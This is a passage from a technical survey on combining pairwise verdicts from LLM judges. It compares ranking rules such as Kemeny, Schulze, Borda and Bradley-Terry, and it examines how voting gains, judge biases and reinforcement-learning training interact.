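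Ranked pairs starts with the largest majority and works down, accepting each result unless it contradicts those already accepted. Here the majorities, with their margins, are B over C (8), A over D (6), C over A (4), B over D (4), A over B (2) and C over D (2). The first four are consistent and already fix the order B, C, A, D. The rule then skips A over B, which would complete a cycle, and accepts C over D. With only ten votes per pair, equal margins are common. They make no difference in this example, but in others the result depends on which comes first, so a developer needs a fixed way to break such ties.

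Schulze's rule also counts indirect victories. A chain of wins is as strong as its smallest margin, and one answer ranks above another if its strongest chain to the other is stronger than the strongest chain back. B beats C by 8 and C beats A by 4, so B has a chain to A of strength 4. A's only chain to B is its direct win, with strength 2, so B ranks above A. C beats A directly by 4, while A reaches C only through B, with strength 2, so C ranks above A. B beats C directly by 8, while C reaches B only through A, with strength 2, so B ranks above C. D beats nobody and comes last, so the order is again B, C, A, D.

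In this example, all three rules overrule the narrowest majority in the cycle, A's 6–4 win over B. They can disagree when there are more answers. Aazami and Bray (2025), in *p-Orderings*, show that Kemeny and ranked pairs belong to one family of rules. Each rule in the family chooses the order with the smallest value of

$$\sum |M_{ij}|^p$$

where the sum runs over the majorities that the order contradicts. Setting $p = 1$ gives Kemeny. A large enough $p$ gives ranked pairs, provided that no margin is zero and no two are equal. As $p$ approaches zero, only the number of contradicted majorities matters, which is known as Slater's rule.

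Suppose one order contradicts majorities of 10 and 2, and another contradicts majorities of 8 and 5. Kemeny ranks the first order higher because the majorities it contradicts add up to 12, compared with 13 for the second. Ranked pairs ranks the second higher because the first contradicts the largest majority. Which rule to use depends on whether several weaker majorities should be able to outweigh a stronger one.

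### Estimating strengths

Fitting the Bradley-Terry model means finding the strengths $\theta_i$ that make the observed votes most likely. At the best fit, each answer's expected number of wins equals its actual number:

$$\sum_{j \neq i} N_{ij} = \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{N_{ij} + N_{ji}}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \theta_j)}}$$

The fitted strengths of the four answers are 0.54 for B, 0.21 for A, −0.10 for C and −0.65 for D, on a scale where the average is zero. With these strengths, B should win 5.8 votes out of ten against A, 6.5 against C and 7.7 against D. These add up to 20, the number of votes B actually won.

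The order is the same as Borda's, as it always is when every pair has the same number of votes. A stronger answer has a better chance than a weaker one against every opponent they share, and a more than even chance against the weaker one itself, so its expected number of wins is higher. Expected wins equal actual wins, so it also won more votes.

The strengths do not capture the cycle. The model gives B a 58% chance of beating A, although A won 60% of those votes, and gives A a 58% chance of beating C, although C won 70%. Reporting only the strengths hides this mismatch, so it helps to compare the predictions with the votes on each pair.

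Bradley-Terry is most useful when some pairs have more votes than others. A win count then favours answers that appeared more often or met weaker opponents, while Bradley-Terry adjusts for the strength of the opponents. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses it to rank 21 LLM judges. Each judge sees two conversations, one with a planted flaw, and has to say which conversation is better, which turn contains the flaw and what kind of flaw it is. The model treats each pair of conversations as an opponent whose strength is its difficulty, so judges can be compared even if they saw different pairs. The ranking changed little when the researchers used only some of the results or a different rating method.

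Pairs can also end up with uneven numbers of results by accident, for instance when a developer discards ties. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* gives an example with three models and eight questions. Model A solves six questions, B five and C two. A question that two models both solve, or both fail, is a tie between them. Without the ties, the three pairs have 5, 8 and 3 results left, and Bradley-Terry ranks B slightly above A. B's odds of beating C are about 4.6 to 1, and A's are about 4.5 to 1. Counting each tie as half a win for both models gives every pair the same number of results and restores the order by questions solved.

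There is also no finite estimate for an answer that wins all its votes, because raising its strength always improves the fit. The usual remedy is to add a prior, an assumption that very large differences in strength are unlikely. Consistent judges produce many unanimous pairs, so the prior may determine much of the distance between the top scores.

Elo ratings, which come from chess, use the same model but update after every match. If $i$ plays $j$, the rating of $i$ changes by

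$$K\left(S - \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(r_j - r_i)/400}}\right)$$

where $S$ is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss, and $K$ is usually 16 or 32. The fraction is the expected result, so a surprising win moves the ratings more than an expected one. The rating of $j$ changes by the same amount in the opposite direction.

Final Elo ratings depend on the order of the matches. Suppose A and B start with equal ratings, $K = 32$, and the only votes are A's 6–4 win over B. If A's six wins come first, B finishes 6 points ahead. If B's four wins come first, A finishes 90 points ahead. A Bradley-Terry fit to the same ten votes puts A 70 points ahead in either order. Elo gives recent games more weight, which makes sense for chess players, whose strength changes, but a judge's votes on a fixed set of answers have no meaningful order. Since all the votes are available, a developer can fit the Bradley-Terry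 model instead.

### Running a knockout

Four answers can meet in three different knockout draws. If the majority of ten votes decides each match, the results are:

| First round | Winners | Final |
|---|---|---|
| A–B and C–D | A and C | C beats A 7–3 |
| A–C and B–D | C and B | B beats C 9–1 |
| A–D and B–C | A and B | A beats B 6–4 |

A random draw therefore gives A, B and C an equal chance of winning, although B has by far the best overall record. Each knockout uses 30 votes, half as many as the round robin. In a cycle, the winner depends on the draw, but a Condorcet winner would win under any draw, so the format does little harm when one answer is clearly the best.

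### What the rules assume about errors

Kemeny's rule has a statistical justification that goes back to Condorcet. He assumed there is a true order and that every vote on every pair has the same chance $p$ of being right, independently of the others. As *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (2025) recounts, he worked out the most likely order for two and three candidates. Young later extended the model to any number of candidates and showed that the most likely order is the one given by Kemeny's rule, which John Kemeny had proposed in 1959.

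The argument is short. If an order agrees with $a$ of the 60 votes, the probability of those votes under that order is

$$p^a (1-p)^{60-a}$$

For any $p$ above one half, this grows with $a$, so the most likely order is the one that agrees with the most votes. The order B, C, A, D agrees with 41 votes and A, B, C, D agrees with 39, so if $p$ is 0.7, the votes are $(0.7/0.3)^2 \approx 5.4$ times as likely under the first order as under the second.

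The most likely order can differ from a ranking of the answers by their chance of being best. If all 24 orders are equally likely before the vote and $p$ is 0.7, adding up the probabilities of the orders that start with each answer gives B an 82% chance of being best, A a 17% chance and C less than 1%. C is second in Kemeny's order, but A is a much better second choice for a single answer, because C could be best only if nine of the ten votes between B and C were wrong.

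Borda's rule puts A second. *A Maximum Likelihood Approach For Selecting Sets of Alternatives* (2012) explains Young's finding that when the votes are noisy enough, the Borda winner is the answer most likely to be best. When $p$ is close to one half, all orders have nearly the same probability, and an answer's chance of being best depends on the average score of the orders that start with it. On average, those orders agree with half of the votes among the other answers. If all pairs have equally many votes, that number is the same for every answer, so only the answer's own wins affect how its chance compares with the others'.

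Real judges violate both of Condorcet's assumptions. They usually make fewer errors on pairs that differ a lot in quality, which Bradley-Terry allows for and Condorcet's model doesn't. Repeated votes from one model are also far from independent. If ten votes on a pair carried only as much information as two independent ones, the factor of 5.4 in the example would fall to 1.4. When the votes come from several models, Kemeny's rule also assumes that the models are equally accurate. *Frustratingly Easy Truth Discovery* (2019) states this condition. If the judges differ in accuracy, their votes need weights, which a later section covers.

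Most other rules that choose a winner cannot be justified in this way. Conitzer and Sandholm showed that any rule can be presented as a most-likely estimate if the votes may depend on each other in arbitrary ways, so this justification is meaningful only when the votes are independent. With independent votes, such an estimate must be consistent, meaning that if two separate batches of votes give the same winner, the combined votes must too. This is because the probability of all the votes is the product of the probabilities of the two batches. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* notes that, under mild conditions, the only consistent rules for choosing winners from voters' rankings are scoring rules, which give a fixed number of points for each place. Borda is a scoring rule, but Copeland, minimax, ranked pairs and Schulze are not.

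The advantage of these four over Borda is that they always choose a Condorcet winner if there is one. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* with five votes on each pair. C beats both A and B by 3–2, and A beats B by 4–1. C is the Condorcet winner, but A and C have six wins each, so Borda and Elo both tie them. No deterministic rule can both always choose a Condorcet winner and be consistent when batches of votes are combined.

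### Near-duplicate answers

Several answers from one model to one prompt are often almost the same, and under some rules these near-copies can change the winner. In the four-answer example, A beats D, the worst answer, by 8–2 and B beats D by 7–3, so each extra copy of D adds 8 wins to A's total and 7 to B's. With four extra copies, A has 49 wins and B has 48, and A replaces B as the Borda winner. The Bradley-Terry winner changes too, since the two rules give the same order in a complete round robin.

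Copies can change Kemeny's winner too, although extra copies of D have no effect here. With five copies of A instead of one, an order that starts with B, then C, overrules five majorities of 2 votes, a total of 10. Putting C first, then the copies of A, then B overrules only B's majority of 8 over C, so the winner changes from B to C. Ranked pairs and Schulze choose B in both cases. Lanctot and colleagues list them among the rules protected against copies, which could matter when a judge compares many similar samples. Removing near-duplicates before the comparison also solves the problem and saves calls to the judge.

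Lanctot and colleagues favour maximal lotteries, a rule that chooses the winner at random. It sets the probabilities by treating the table of margins as a game in which two players each pick an answer, and the player with the better answer scores its margin over the other. The solution is a set of probabilities that no opposing choice can beat on average. In the example, these are 57% for A, 29% for B and 14% for C. The rule is protected against copies, always chooses a Condorcet winner when there is one, and is consistent when batches are combined. Randomness makes it possible to have all three properties together. However, the probabilities balance the cycle and do not estimate quality. Under Condorcet's model with $p = 0.7$, A has only a 17% chance of being the best answer.

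### Computing cost

Most rules require negligible computation. Lanctot and colleagues give the running time for $m$ candidates as proportional to $m$ for Borda, $m^2$ for Copeland, $m^3$ for ranked pairs and Schulze, and $m!$ for Kemeny. Finding the Kemeny order is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large set of candidates.

This hardly matters for the small sets in best-of-N selection or reinforcement learning. Eight answers have 40,320 possible orders, and a computer can check all of them almost instantly. Sixteen answers have about 21 trillion, but a program can find the best one in about a million steps by working out the best order for every subset of answers, starting with the smallest. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* computed exact Kemeny rankings of 20 models with a standard optimisation method. Some training systems use faster greedy approximations, which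 a later section describes, but the calls to the judge take far more compute than either calculation.

### How often the rules disagree

The largest comparison of ranking rules for language models is *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling*, from March 2026. It applied 72 ranking methods from its software library, Scorio, to 20 models on four sets of olympiad-style mathematics problems. Each set had 30 questions, and each model attempted every question 80 times. Each question counted as one vote, which ranked the models by how often they solved it.

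With all 80 attempts, the rules mostly agreed. Depending on the problem set, between 19 and 34 of the other methods gave exactly the same order as average accuracy, and the average Kendall correlation with that order was 0.93 to 0.95. When the four sets were pooled, Kemeny matched the accuracy order exactly, and Borda, Copeland, ranked pairs and Schulze came close. Minimax differed most, and on one set its correlation fell to 0.68, so about one pair of models in six was in the opposite order. This fits the worked example, where minimax got the lower places wrong because it scored each answer on only one result.

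The amount of data mattered more than the choice among the better rules. When the researchers cut the attempts per question from 80 to one, 21 methods tied for the best agreement with the full accuracy order on the pooled problems, with an average correlation of 0.865. The tied methods included Borda, Copeland, minimax, ranked pairs and Schulze.

That tie occurs because, with one attempt, a question only separates the models that solved it from those that didn't. If one model solves 20 questions and another solves 15, the first wins on exactly five more questions than it loses, whichever questions they are. The margin between any two models is the difference in their scores, so the margins cannot form a cycle. With 80 attempts, cycles become possible, but each question still ranks all the models consistently. An LLM judge that compares pairs in separate calls can produce a cycle on a single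 question, so the rules probably disagree more often on its votes than they did in this study.

Lanctot and colleagues found similar agreement when they ranked eight game-playing programs, using 54 Atari games as the voters. All nine of their rules put the same program first. That program was a Condorcet winner, so the comparison did not test how the rules handle a cycle at the top. Kemeny, ranked pairs and Schulze gave the same full ranking, and Borda and Copeland gave another that differed only in swapping fourth and fifth place.

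They also used past results of the board game Diplomacy to predict how the seven players in a new game would finish. Copeland made the fewest errors, and Borda made more than Elo, but the differences were less than half a pair of players per game, out of 21 pairs. The data covered 31,049 games and 52,958 players, so most pairs of players had never met, whereas a round robin compares every pair of answers.

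*LLMs Judge Themselves* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the rules on rankings from LLM judges. Six models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered the same questions, and each then ranked all six answers, including its own. The researchers combined the rankings for each question with each rule and compared the result with the models' positions in Chatbot Arena. On a set of general questions, the average Pearson correlation was 0.367 for Kemeny, 0.342 for Copeland and 0.302 for Borda, compared with 0.313 for the best single judge.

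Gao and colleagues conclude that Kemeny is the best of these rules, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests. The correlations varied greatly from question to question, with a standard deviation of about 0.5. When measured by Kendall correlation instead, Borda beat Copeland, and another rule, Dodgson's, slightly beat Kemeny. The study also scored each question's ranking against a general ranking of the models, although the best model overall does not write the best answer to every question. Each judge also ranked all the answers at once, so its own verdicts could not form a cycle.

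### Choosing a rule for the purpose

A simple way to pick one answer from a round robin is to choose the Condorcet winner if there is one, and otherwise the answer with the most wins. The economist Duncan Black proposed this combination in 1958. It takes no extra computation, and it chooses B in the four-answer example. Ranked pairs is safer if near-duplicates are common and hard to remove.

When the leading answers form a cycle, collecting a few more votes may help more than choosing a better rule. In the example, the cycle depends on A's 6–4 win over B. Even if B had a 60% chance of winning each vote, A would win at least six of ten independent votes 17% of the time. Extra judge calls are therefore most useful for comparing A and B, in both orders, since a clear majority for B would make it the Condorcet winner. If A's lead holds up, the judge's preferences among these three answers are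 inconsistent, and no rule can identify which one is mistaken from the votes alone.

Kemeny is a good default for a full order of up to about 20 answers, because it has a clear statistical meaning and is easy to compute at that size. The scores of the other orders show how firm the result is. With a lead of 41 votes to 39, changing a single vote between A and B would produce a tie. Bradley-Terry is more practical for longer lists, or when many pairs have few or no votes.

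An order is not enough if a later step depends on how much better one answer is than another. Kemeny, ranked pairs and Schulze give the order B, C, A but not the distances between the answers. Copeland scores are coarse, with only eight values for eight answers when no pair is tied. Win rates and Bradley-Terry strengths are finer. The two give the same order in a complete round robin, but win rates are easier to use because they stay between 0 and 1 even when an answer wins every vote.

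## Why aggregation helps some judges more than others

Two judges with the same accuracy can gain very different amounts from extra votes, because their errors can be spread differently across pairs. For each pair in which one answer is better, let $q$ be the probability that a single vote picks that answer. A judge might have $q = 0.99$ on an easy pair, 0.6 on a close one, and 0.1 on a pair whose worse answer contains a mistake the judge usually misses.

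### From one vote to many

The accuracy of a single vote is the average of $q$ over all pairs. If a developer collects an odd number of votes $n$ on a pair, the majority is correct with probability

$$P_n(q) = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} q^k (1-q)^{n-k}$$

This is the formula behind Condorcet's jury theorem, which assumes independent votes that are equally likely to be right. Repeated calls on one pair, with the same prompt and order, meet both conditions because the model draws each verdict independently from the same probabilities. Votes across a whole test set do not, because $q$ differs from pair to pair. If a judge gets a pair wrong once, that pair probably has a low $q$, so the next vote on it is more likely than average to be wrong too. A developer therefore has to apply the theorem to each pair separately, not to the judge's average accuracy.

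With unlimited votes, the majority is right wherever $q$ is above one half and wrong wherever it is below, so accuracy equals the share of pairs with $q$ above one half. The aggregation gain in this limit is

$$\text{gain} = \mathbb{E}\big[(1-q)\,\mathbf{1}_{q>1/2}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[q\,\mathbf{1}_{q<1/2}\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs and $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The first term counts the errors that voting removes on pairs where the judge leans towards the right answer. The second counts the lucky hits that voting takes away on pairs where it leans towards the wrong one.

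Majority voting on exam questions can both correct wrong answers and make right ones wrong. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) had eight reasoning models answer each of 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test five times. For a small seven-billion-parameter model, voting corrected 98 wrong first answers but made 58 right ones wrong, which raised accuracy by 3.9 percentage points. For GPT-5, it corrected 18 of about 28 wrong first answers and made no right ones wrong, which raised accuracy by 1.7 points. Ku calls the large models' errors deterministic, but these corrections mean that most of GPT-5's wrong first answers were random slips.

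How many votes a pair needs depends on how far $q$ is from one half. At $q = 0.75$, nine votes give the right majority 95% of the time, while at $q = 0.55$ it takes about 270. The first few votes therefore deliver most of the achievable gain, and the remaining close pairs need many more. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, likewise found that most of the improvement came within three to five votes when six judges checked whether research reports and coding sessions met specific requirements.

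*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for models that train on the majority of their own answers. It separates the error from sampling too few answers, which shrinks exponentially with more samples, from the error of a wrong underlying majority, which more samples do not reduce. It also notes that a model can favour a wrong answer as decisively as a right one. Without labels or another outside check, a developer cannot tell whether a judge's chance of being right on a given pair is above or below one half.

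### Two invented judges

A hypothetical hesitant judge has $q = 0.75$ on 75% of pairs and $q = 0.30$ on the other 25%. A second, decisive judge leans the same way on every pair but much more strongly, with $q = 0.97$ on the first group and $q = 0.05$ on the second.

| Votes per pair | Hesitant judge | Decisive judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.75% | 74.0% |
| 3 | 68.7% | 75.0% |
| 5 | 71.3% | 75.0% |
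| 11 | 74.4% | 75.0% |
| Unlimited | 75% | 75% |

Unlimited voting removes the hesitant judge's errors on 18.75% of pairs and loses its lucky correct answers on 7.5%, a net gain of 11.25 percentage points. The decisive judge gains one point, because voting removes errors on 2.25% of pairs and loses lucky correct answers on 1.25%.

Suppose reinforcement learning turned the hesitant judge into the decisive one. Its one-vote accuracy would rise by ten points, but it would still lean the wrong way on the same quarter of the pairs. Aggregating nine votes from the original judge would already have reached 73.8% accuracy. Training that only makes a judge more decisive therefore captures the gain that aggregation would otherwise provide. The training may still be worthwhile, because one call uses less compute than nine.

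Training can also teach a judge to recognise differences it used to miss, which raises $q$ on those pairs from below one half to above it. If the hesitant judge learned to lean the right way on 85% of pairs, with the same two values of $q$, its one-vote accuracy would be 68.25% and its limit 85%, so its gain would grow to 16.75 points.

If training did both, so that $q$ was 0.97 on 85% of pairs and 0.05 on the rest, one vote would be right 83.2% of the time and unlimited votes would add only 1.8 points. So a small gain from voting after training doesn't show that the judge learned nothing new. To find out, a developer has to compare the accuracy of many votes before and after training. If it hasn't changed, training has mainly made the judge's votes more consistent.

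### How much repeated votes agree

A single number, the correlation $\rho$ between the errors of two votes on the same pair, summarises how decisive a judge is. If $p$ is the judge's average accuracy, then

$$\rho = \frac{\text{variance of } q}{p(1-p)}$$

The correlation is 0 if $q$ is the same on every pair, which is the condition for applying the jury theorem to a whole test set, and 1 if repeated votes on a pair always agree. It is 0.16 for the hesitant judge and 0.82 for the decisive judge.

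Real judges can be even more decisive. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, sampled repeated votes at a temperature of 0.7 on LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately misleading pairs. The correlation $\rho$ was between 0.94 and 0.97 for judges from the Qwen3 family and between 0.66 and 0.71 for MiniMax models. They also used $\rho$ to predict the accuracy of a majority vote, assuming that $q$ follows a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. The median error was 0.8 points, compared with 7.8 points when they assumed independent votes. They estimated $\rho$ from the same votes whose majority they predicted, so the result supports the form of the model more than its ability to forecast.

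Two calls per pair are enough for a rough estimate of $\rho$. If the two verdicts disagree on a share $D$ of the pairs, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{D}{2p(1-p)}$$

Estimating $p$ requires labelled pairs, but $D$ alone gives an upper bound on the gain. On a pair where the judge is right more often than not ($q > 1/2$), voting can add at most $1-q$, the chance of an error. Two calls disagree with probability $2q(1-q)$, which is at least as large, so the gain from repeating calls cannot exceed the rate at which two calls disagree. In Feng and colleagues' experiment, repeated calls in the same order would disagree on at most 6% of pairs, so any number of extra calls could add at most six points. The actual gain is usually well below the bound. For the hesitant judge, $D$ is 39% and the gain is 11 points.

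### Three kinds of error

An error can be random from call to call, fixed for one particular pair, or part of a consistent bias that affects many pairs in the same way. Repeated votes, swapping the order and a ranking rule repair different errors:

| Error | Repeated votes | Swapping the order | Ranking rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random from call to call | Repair it where the judge leans the right way | Helps only as an extra vote | Can help by combining evidence from several pairs |
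| Fixed for one pair | No help | No help, unless the order caused the error | Can repair it if other comparisons contradict it |
| Bias towards a position | No help in a single order | Largely cancels it | Cannot be relied on |
| Bias towards length or style | No help | No help | No help |

Position bias means that $q$ depends on the order in which the judge sees the two answers. If $q$ is 0.9 in one order and 0.4 in the other, and each order gets half the votes, the votes still favor the better answer on average. This works less well for a decisive judge. If $q$ is 0.99 in one order and 0.03 in the other, about 82% of ten-vote rounds end in a 5–5 tie, which reveals the position bias but not the better answer.

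None of the three remedies removes a preference for longer answers. A judge with this preference favours the same answer in every call and in both orders, and the preference never produces a cycle, so a developer has to correct for it separately. Yang and colleagues tested several judges by adding harmless padding to answers. The smallest Qwen3 model scored 0.55 on their measure of bias towards the padded text, and 32% of its verdicts changed with the order. The MiniMax models scored about 0.13, and between 12% and 15% of their verdicts changed. More accurate judges were less biased, but none was free of bias.

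The difference between random and consistent errors also matters when verdicts serve as rewards. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, corrupted the rewards for a small model's answers to mathematics problems and measured the cosine between the corrupted and correct training updates, which is 1 when both point the same way. Flipping 20% of the rewards at random left the cosine at about 1 because errors on different problems cancelled out. Flipping the same share by a rule that marked the longest correct answers wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right lowered the cosine to 0.29. When the rule changed 31% of the rewards, the update pointed slightly away from the correct direction.

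### Errors that a ranking rule can detect

A ranking rule can repair an error only if the error contradicts other verdicts. Suppose that three answers have the true order A, B, C, and the judge makes one mistake:

| Mistake | Verdicts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| C beats A | A beats B, B beats C, C beats A | A cycle |
| B beats A | B beats A, B beats C, A beats C | The order B, A, C |
| C beats B | A beats B, A beats C, C beats B | The order A, C, B |

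Only the mistake about the best and worst answers creates a contradiction. If the judge wrongly prefers B to A, its verdicts still form a coherent ranking, and every rule will pick B.

Judges tend to make more mistakes on answers of similar quality. Suppose the true order is A, B, C, and a judge votes once, independently, on each pair. If it is right 70% of the time on neighbouring answers and 90% of the time on A and C, its votes give the true order 44% of the time, a cycle 13% of the time, and a consistent but wrong ranking 43% of the time.

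Longer lists provide more evidence against a mistake between distant answers. Suppose a judge compares every pair of eight answers and makes one mistake, preferring the worst answer to the best. Each of the six answers between them then forms a cycle with those two. Kemeny's rule restores the true order, because reversing the mistaken verdict removes all six cycles. Counting wins leaves the best answer tied with the second best, at six wins each.

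How much a ranking rule helps also depends on the size of the majorities. If A beats B by 8–2, B beats C by 7–3 and C beats A by 6–4, Kemeny's rule overrules C's mistaken win over A because it has the smallest majority. If C instead beats A by 9–1, the smallest majority is for B's correct win over C, so the rule overrules that one. If the votes are unanimous on every pair, the three ways of breaking the cycle tie. A decisive judge can therefore make both repeated votes and a ranking rule less useful, because its fixed errors produce majorities as large as its correct verdicts do.

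### Reading the probabilities directly

Repeated calls estimate how strongly a judge leans towards an answer, but some models also report the probability of each possible verdict. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang and colleagues tested ways of using these probabilities with GPT-4o and three open models of seven or eight billion parameters. The test data were 2,985 pairs from RewardBench and 1,132 from MT-Bench. The judges scored answers singly, scored two answers together, or picked the better of two, with and without writing an explanation first. The mean of the distribution was more accurate than the most likely verdict in 92 of 120 comparisons.

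One experiment showed how much information a judge's probabilities can still contain when its verdict changes with the order of the responses. Llama-3.1-8B judged each pair in both orders and could call a tie. The researchers either took the most likely verdict in each order and combined the two, or averaged the probabilities across orders and then took the most likely verdict. Combining the verdicts gave an accuracy of 56.7% on RewardBench and 57.5% on MT-Bench, while averaging the probabilities first gave 73.1% and 78.1%.

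Much of this difference comes from ties. When the two verdicts conflict, combining them gives a tie, which counts as half a correct answer, whereas averaging the probabilities usually picks a winner. To add 16 points on RewardBench, those picks must have been right on roughly two thirds or more of the pairs where the two methods differed. When the researchers used the mean preference instead of the most likely verdict, accuracy was 73.2% whether they averaged the two orders before or after computing it. The loss therefore comes from reducing each order to a single verdict before combining them. When a model doesn't report its probabilities, sampling several votes in each order avoids some of that loss.

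Averaging first also has a drawback. On RewardBench, it raised the squared error, which penalises confident mistakes, from 0.240 to 0.265 when the method returned only the most likely verdict. If a later step uses the judge's certainty, it should receive the average preference and not just the winner.

Written reasoning made the judges' distributions narrower in every setting Wang and colleagues measured. When judges picked the better of two RewardBench answers, the average standard deviation (at most 0.5) fell from 0.318 to 0.215 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.065 to 0.002 for GPT-4o. Once a judge has written an argument for one answer, it is nearly certain to choose that answer.

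Reasoning lowered accuracy in 30 of 40 comparisons in which judges scored answers and the researchers used the mean, but it often helped the small models when they had to pick a winner. Llama-3.1-8B reached 74.2% on RewardBench with reasoning and 68.6% without it. The narrow distributions also make these judges look more repeatable than they are. Each one describes the verdict after a single piece of reasoning, generated by always choosing the most likely next word. At a higher temperature, a judge may reason differently on a new call and reach the opposite verdict, and repeated votes can make use of that variation.

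### Whether reinforcement learning uses up the gain

Reinforcement learning and voting both depend on variation between attempts at the same problem. In the training method described earlier, a pair changes the judge only if some of the judge's eight attempts at it are right and some are wrong. At $q = 0.5$, this happens more than 99% of the time, but at $q = 0.97$, all eight attempts are right 78% of the time, and at $q = 0.05$, all eight are wrong 66% of the time. The judge therefore learns mostly from pairs on which its verdict varies, and as training makes those verdicts more reliable, less variation remains for voting to average out.

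The clearest case is a model trained with a reward for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. *PowerFlow* (2026) proves that, under an idealised version of this training, the model converges to always giving the answer that was most common at the start. If the idealised training were applied separately to each pair, the hesitant judge would reach 75% accuracy with one vote, and further votes would not improve it.

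Experiments on reasoning problems initially show a similar pattern. In *Steepest Paths First* (2026), 40 steps of such training raised the accuracy of a single sample from 42.8% to 62.8%. After 100 steps, accuracy had slipped to 59.7%, and the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 32 attempts had fallen 4.9 points below its starting level. On 82 problems that the original model had failed in all of its first 32 attempts, the model went from giving its usual wrong answer 22% of the time to giving it 36% of the time.

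The usual measure of variety, average uncertainty over the next word, would not have revealed this. The model had become more certain at a few decisive points in its reasoning, but the average also included thousands of routine words, so it hardly changed. For a judge, the disagreement between repeated verdicts is a better measure.

Training on correct answers can also teach a model something new, so it need not leave the limit where it was. Wilson and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on the same mathematics problems, rewarding one for correct answers and the other for agreeing with its own majority. After 20 steps, they tested both on 500 other problems:

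| Reward during training | Change in accuracy, one sample | Change in accuracy, majority of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | +26.2 points | +9.9 points |
| Agreement with the majority | +23.7 points | +2.6 points |

With correct answers as the reward, voting's advantage over a single sample shrank by about 16 points, even though the majority's accuracy rose. With the majority as the reward, the advantage shrank by 21 points, and almost all of the improvement was in single samples. We would expect this pattern based on the invented judges.

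Part of the shrinkage in the voting gain may come from learning the answer format, since Qwen3-4B-Base is not instruction-tuned. At the start of training, the grading program could read an answer in only 67% of the model's responses. In the run that rewarded correct answers, that share rose to 75% by step 20. Unreadable responses drop out of a vote, so learning the format improves single samples more than majorities. An instruction-tuned judge's voting gain might therefore shrink less. These were also short runs of a single model on open-ended mathematics questions, where wrong answers can differ from each other, while a judge choosing between two answers can be wrong in only one way.

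The experiment also suggests that rewarding the majority answer can do more than sharpen a model's existing preferences. On 66 difficult problems, the original model's most common answer was wrong. After training on the majority answers to other problems, the model's most common answer was right on 13 of the 66, about three times as many as resampling the original model would correct by chance. Training on one problem changes how the model handles others, and analyzing each problem separately leaves out this effect.

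Reinforcement learning does not always remove the benefit of voting. *MR. Judge* (2025) trained judges to evaluate answers about images, first on examples and then with reinforcement learning, and found that majority voting at a temperature of 0.9 improved them.

Developers can also train a model for use with voting. *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) rewards the result of the majority vote instead of each separate answer, which concentrates learning on problems close to the voting threshold. With eleven votes, raising $q$ from 0.45 to 0.55 increases the majority's accuracy from 37% to 63%, while raising it from 0.9 to 1 adds only 0.03 percentage points. However, the model learns almost nothing from a problem with $q$ near zero. One remedy is to start with a lower threshold, such as 10% of the votes, and raise it towards one half as the model improves.

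## Judges before and after reinforcement learning: what has been measured

We found no study that applies the same voting rules to one model before and after its training as a judge, so the evidence on whether training shrinks the aggregation gain is indirect. A simple direct test would be to give the base judge and the RL-trained judge the same pairs, collect the same number of votes for each order of the two answers at the same temperature, and apply each rule to both sets of votes. With eight answers per question and five votes in each order, comparing every pair on 100 questions would take 56,000 calls in total for the two judges.

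The closest published experiment is in *RRC*, where Wang and colleagues collected eight votes on each pair and resolved cycles with an approximation of Kemeny's rule. However, they trained their judge on written examples, not with reinforcement learning, and did not test the procedure on the untrained model. They measured how well another model learned from the resulting rewards, not how accurate the rankings were.

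Other studies cover only part of the comparison. Some report a judge's consistency before and after reinforcement learning but do not collect repeated votes from the base judge. Others count repeated votes, but only after training.

### Verdicts in both orders

The best before-and-after figures come from JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs of GPT-4o answers to difficult questions, with one right and one wrong answer in each pair. Whitehouse and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on it before and after training it into their judge J1. *J4R* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a Salesforce study, reports the same comparison for CompassJudger-7B, which was already a specialised judge. The table shows how often each judge was right in both orders of the answers, in only one, or in neither, calculated from the published accuracy and consistency figures.

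| Judge | Both orders | One order | Neither | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32.3% | 45.1% | 22.6% | 54.9% |
| J1 | 42.0% | 30.5% | 27.5% | 57.3% |
| J1, rewarded for consistency | 45.4% | 26.1% | 28.5% | 58.5% |
| CompassJudger-7B | 49.1% | 31.1% | 19.7% | 64.7% |
| J4R | 56.9% | 18.9% | 24.3% | 66.3% |

Training made both judges much more consistent but only slightly more accurate. J4R's share of pairs right in both orders was 7.7 points higher than CompassJudger's, and its share wrong in both was 4.6 points higher. Its average accuracy was only 1.6 points higher, a difference of about 11 verdicts out of 700. Results were similar on ReasoningJudgeBench, a set of 1,483 pairs that Xu, Zhou and colleagues built, where the share of pairs right in both orders rose from 37.7% to 45.0%, the share wrong in both rose from 30.9% to 35.5%, and average accuracy rose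 from 53.4% to 54.8%.

This is close to the hypothetical judge that became more decisive without learning much. Combining the verdicts from both orders cannot change the result when they already agree, so training reduced the share of pairs on which combining could help, from 45% to between 26% and 31% for J1 and from 31% to 19% for J4R. When J4R's training removed flips, the net change favoured the right answer a little over 60% of the time. Averaging the probabilities from the two orders might have done about as well without any training. In Wang, Zhang and Choi's experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, averaging was right on roughly two thirds or more of the pairs it newly decided, although on an easier benchmark.

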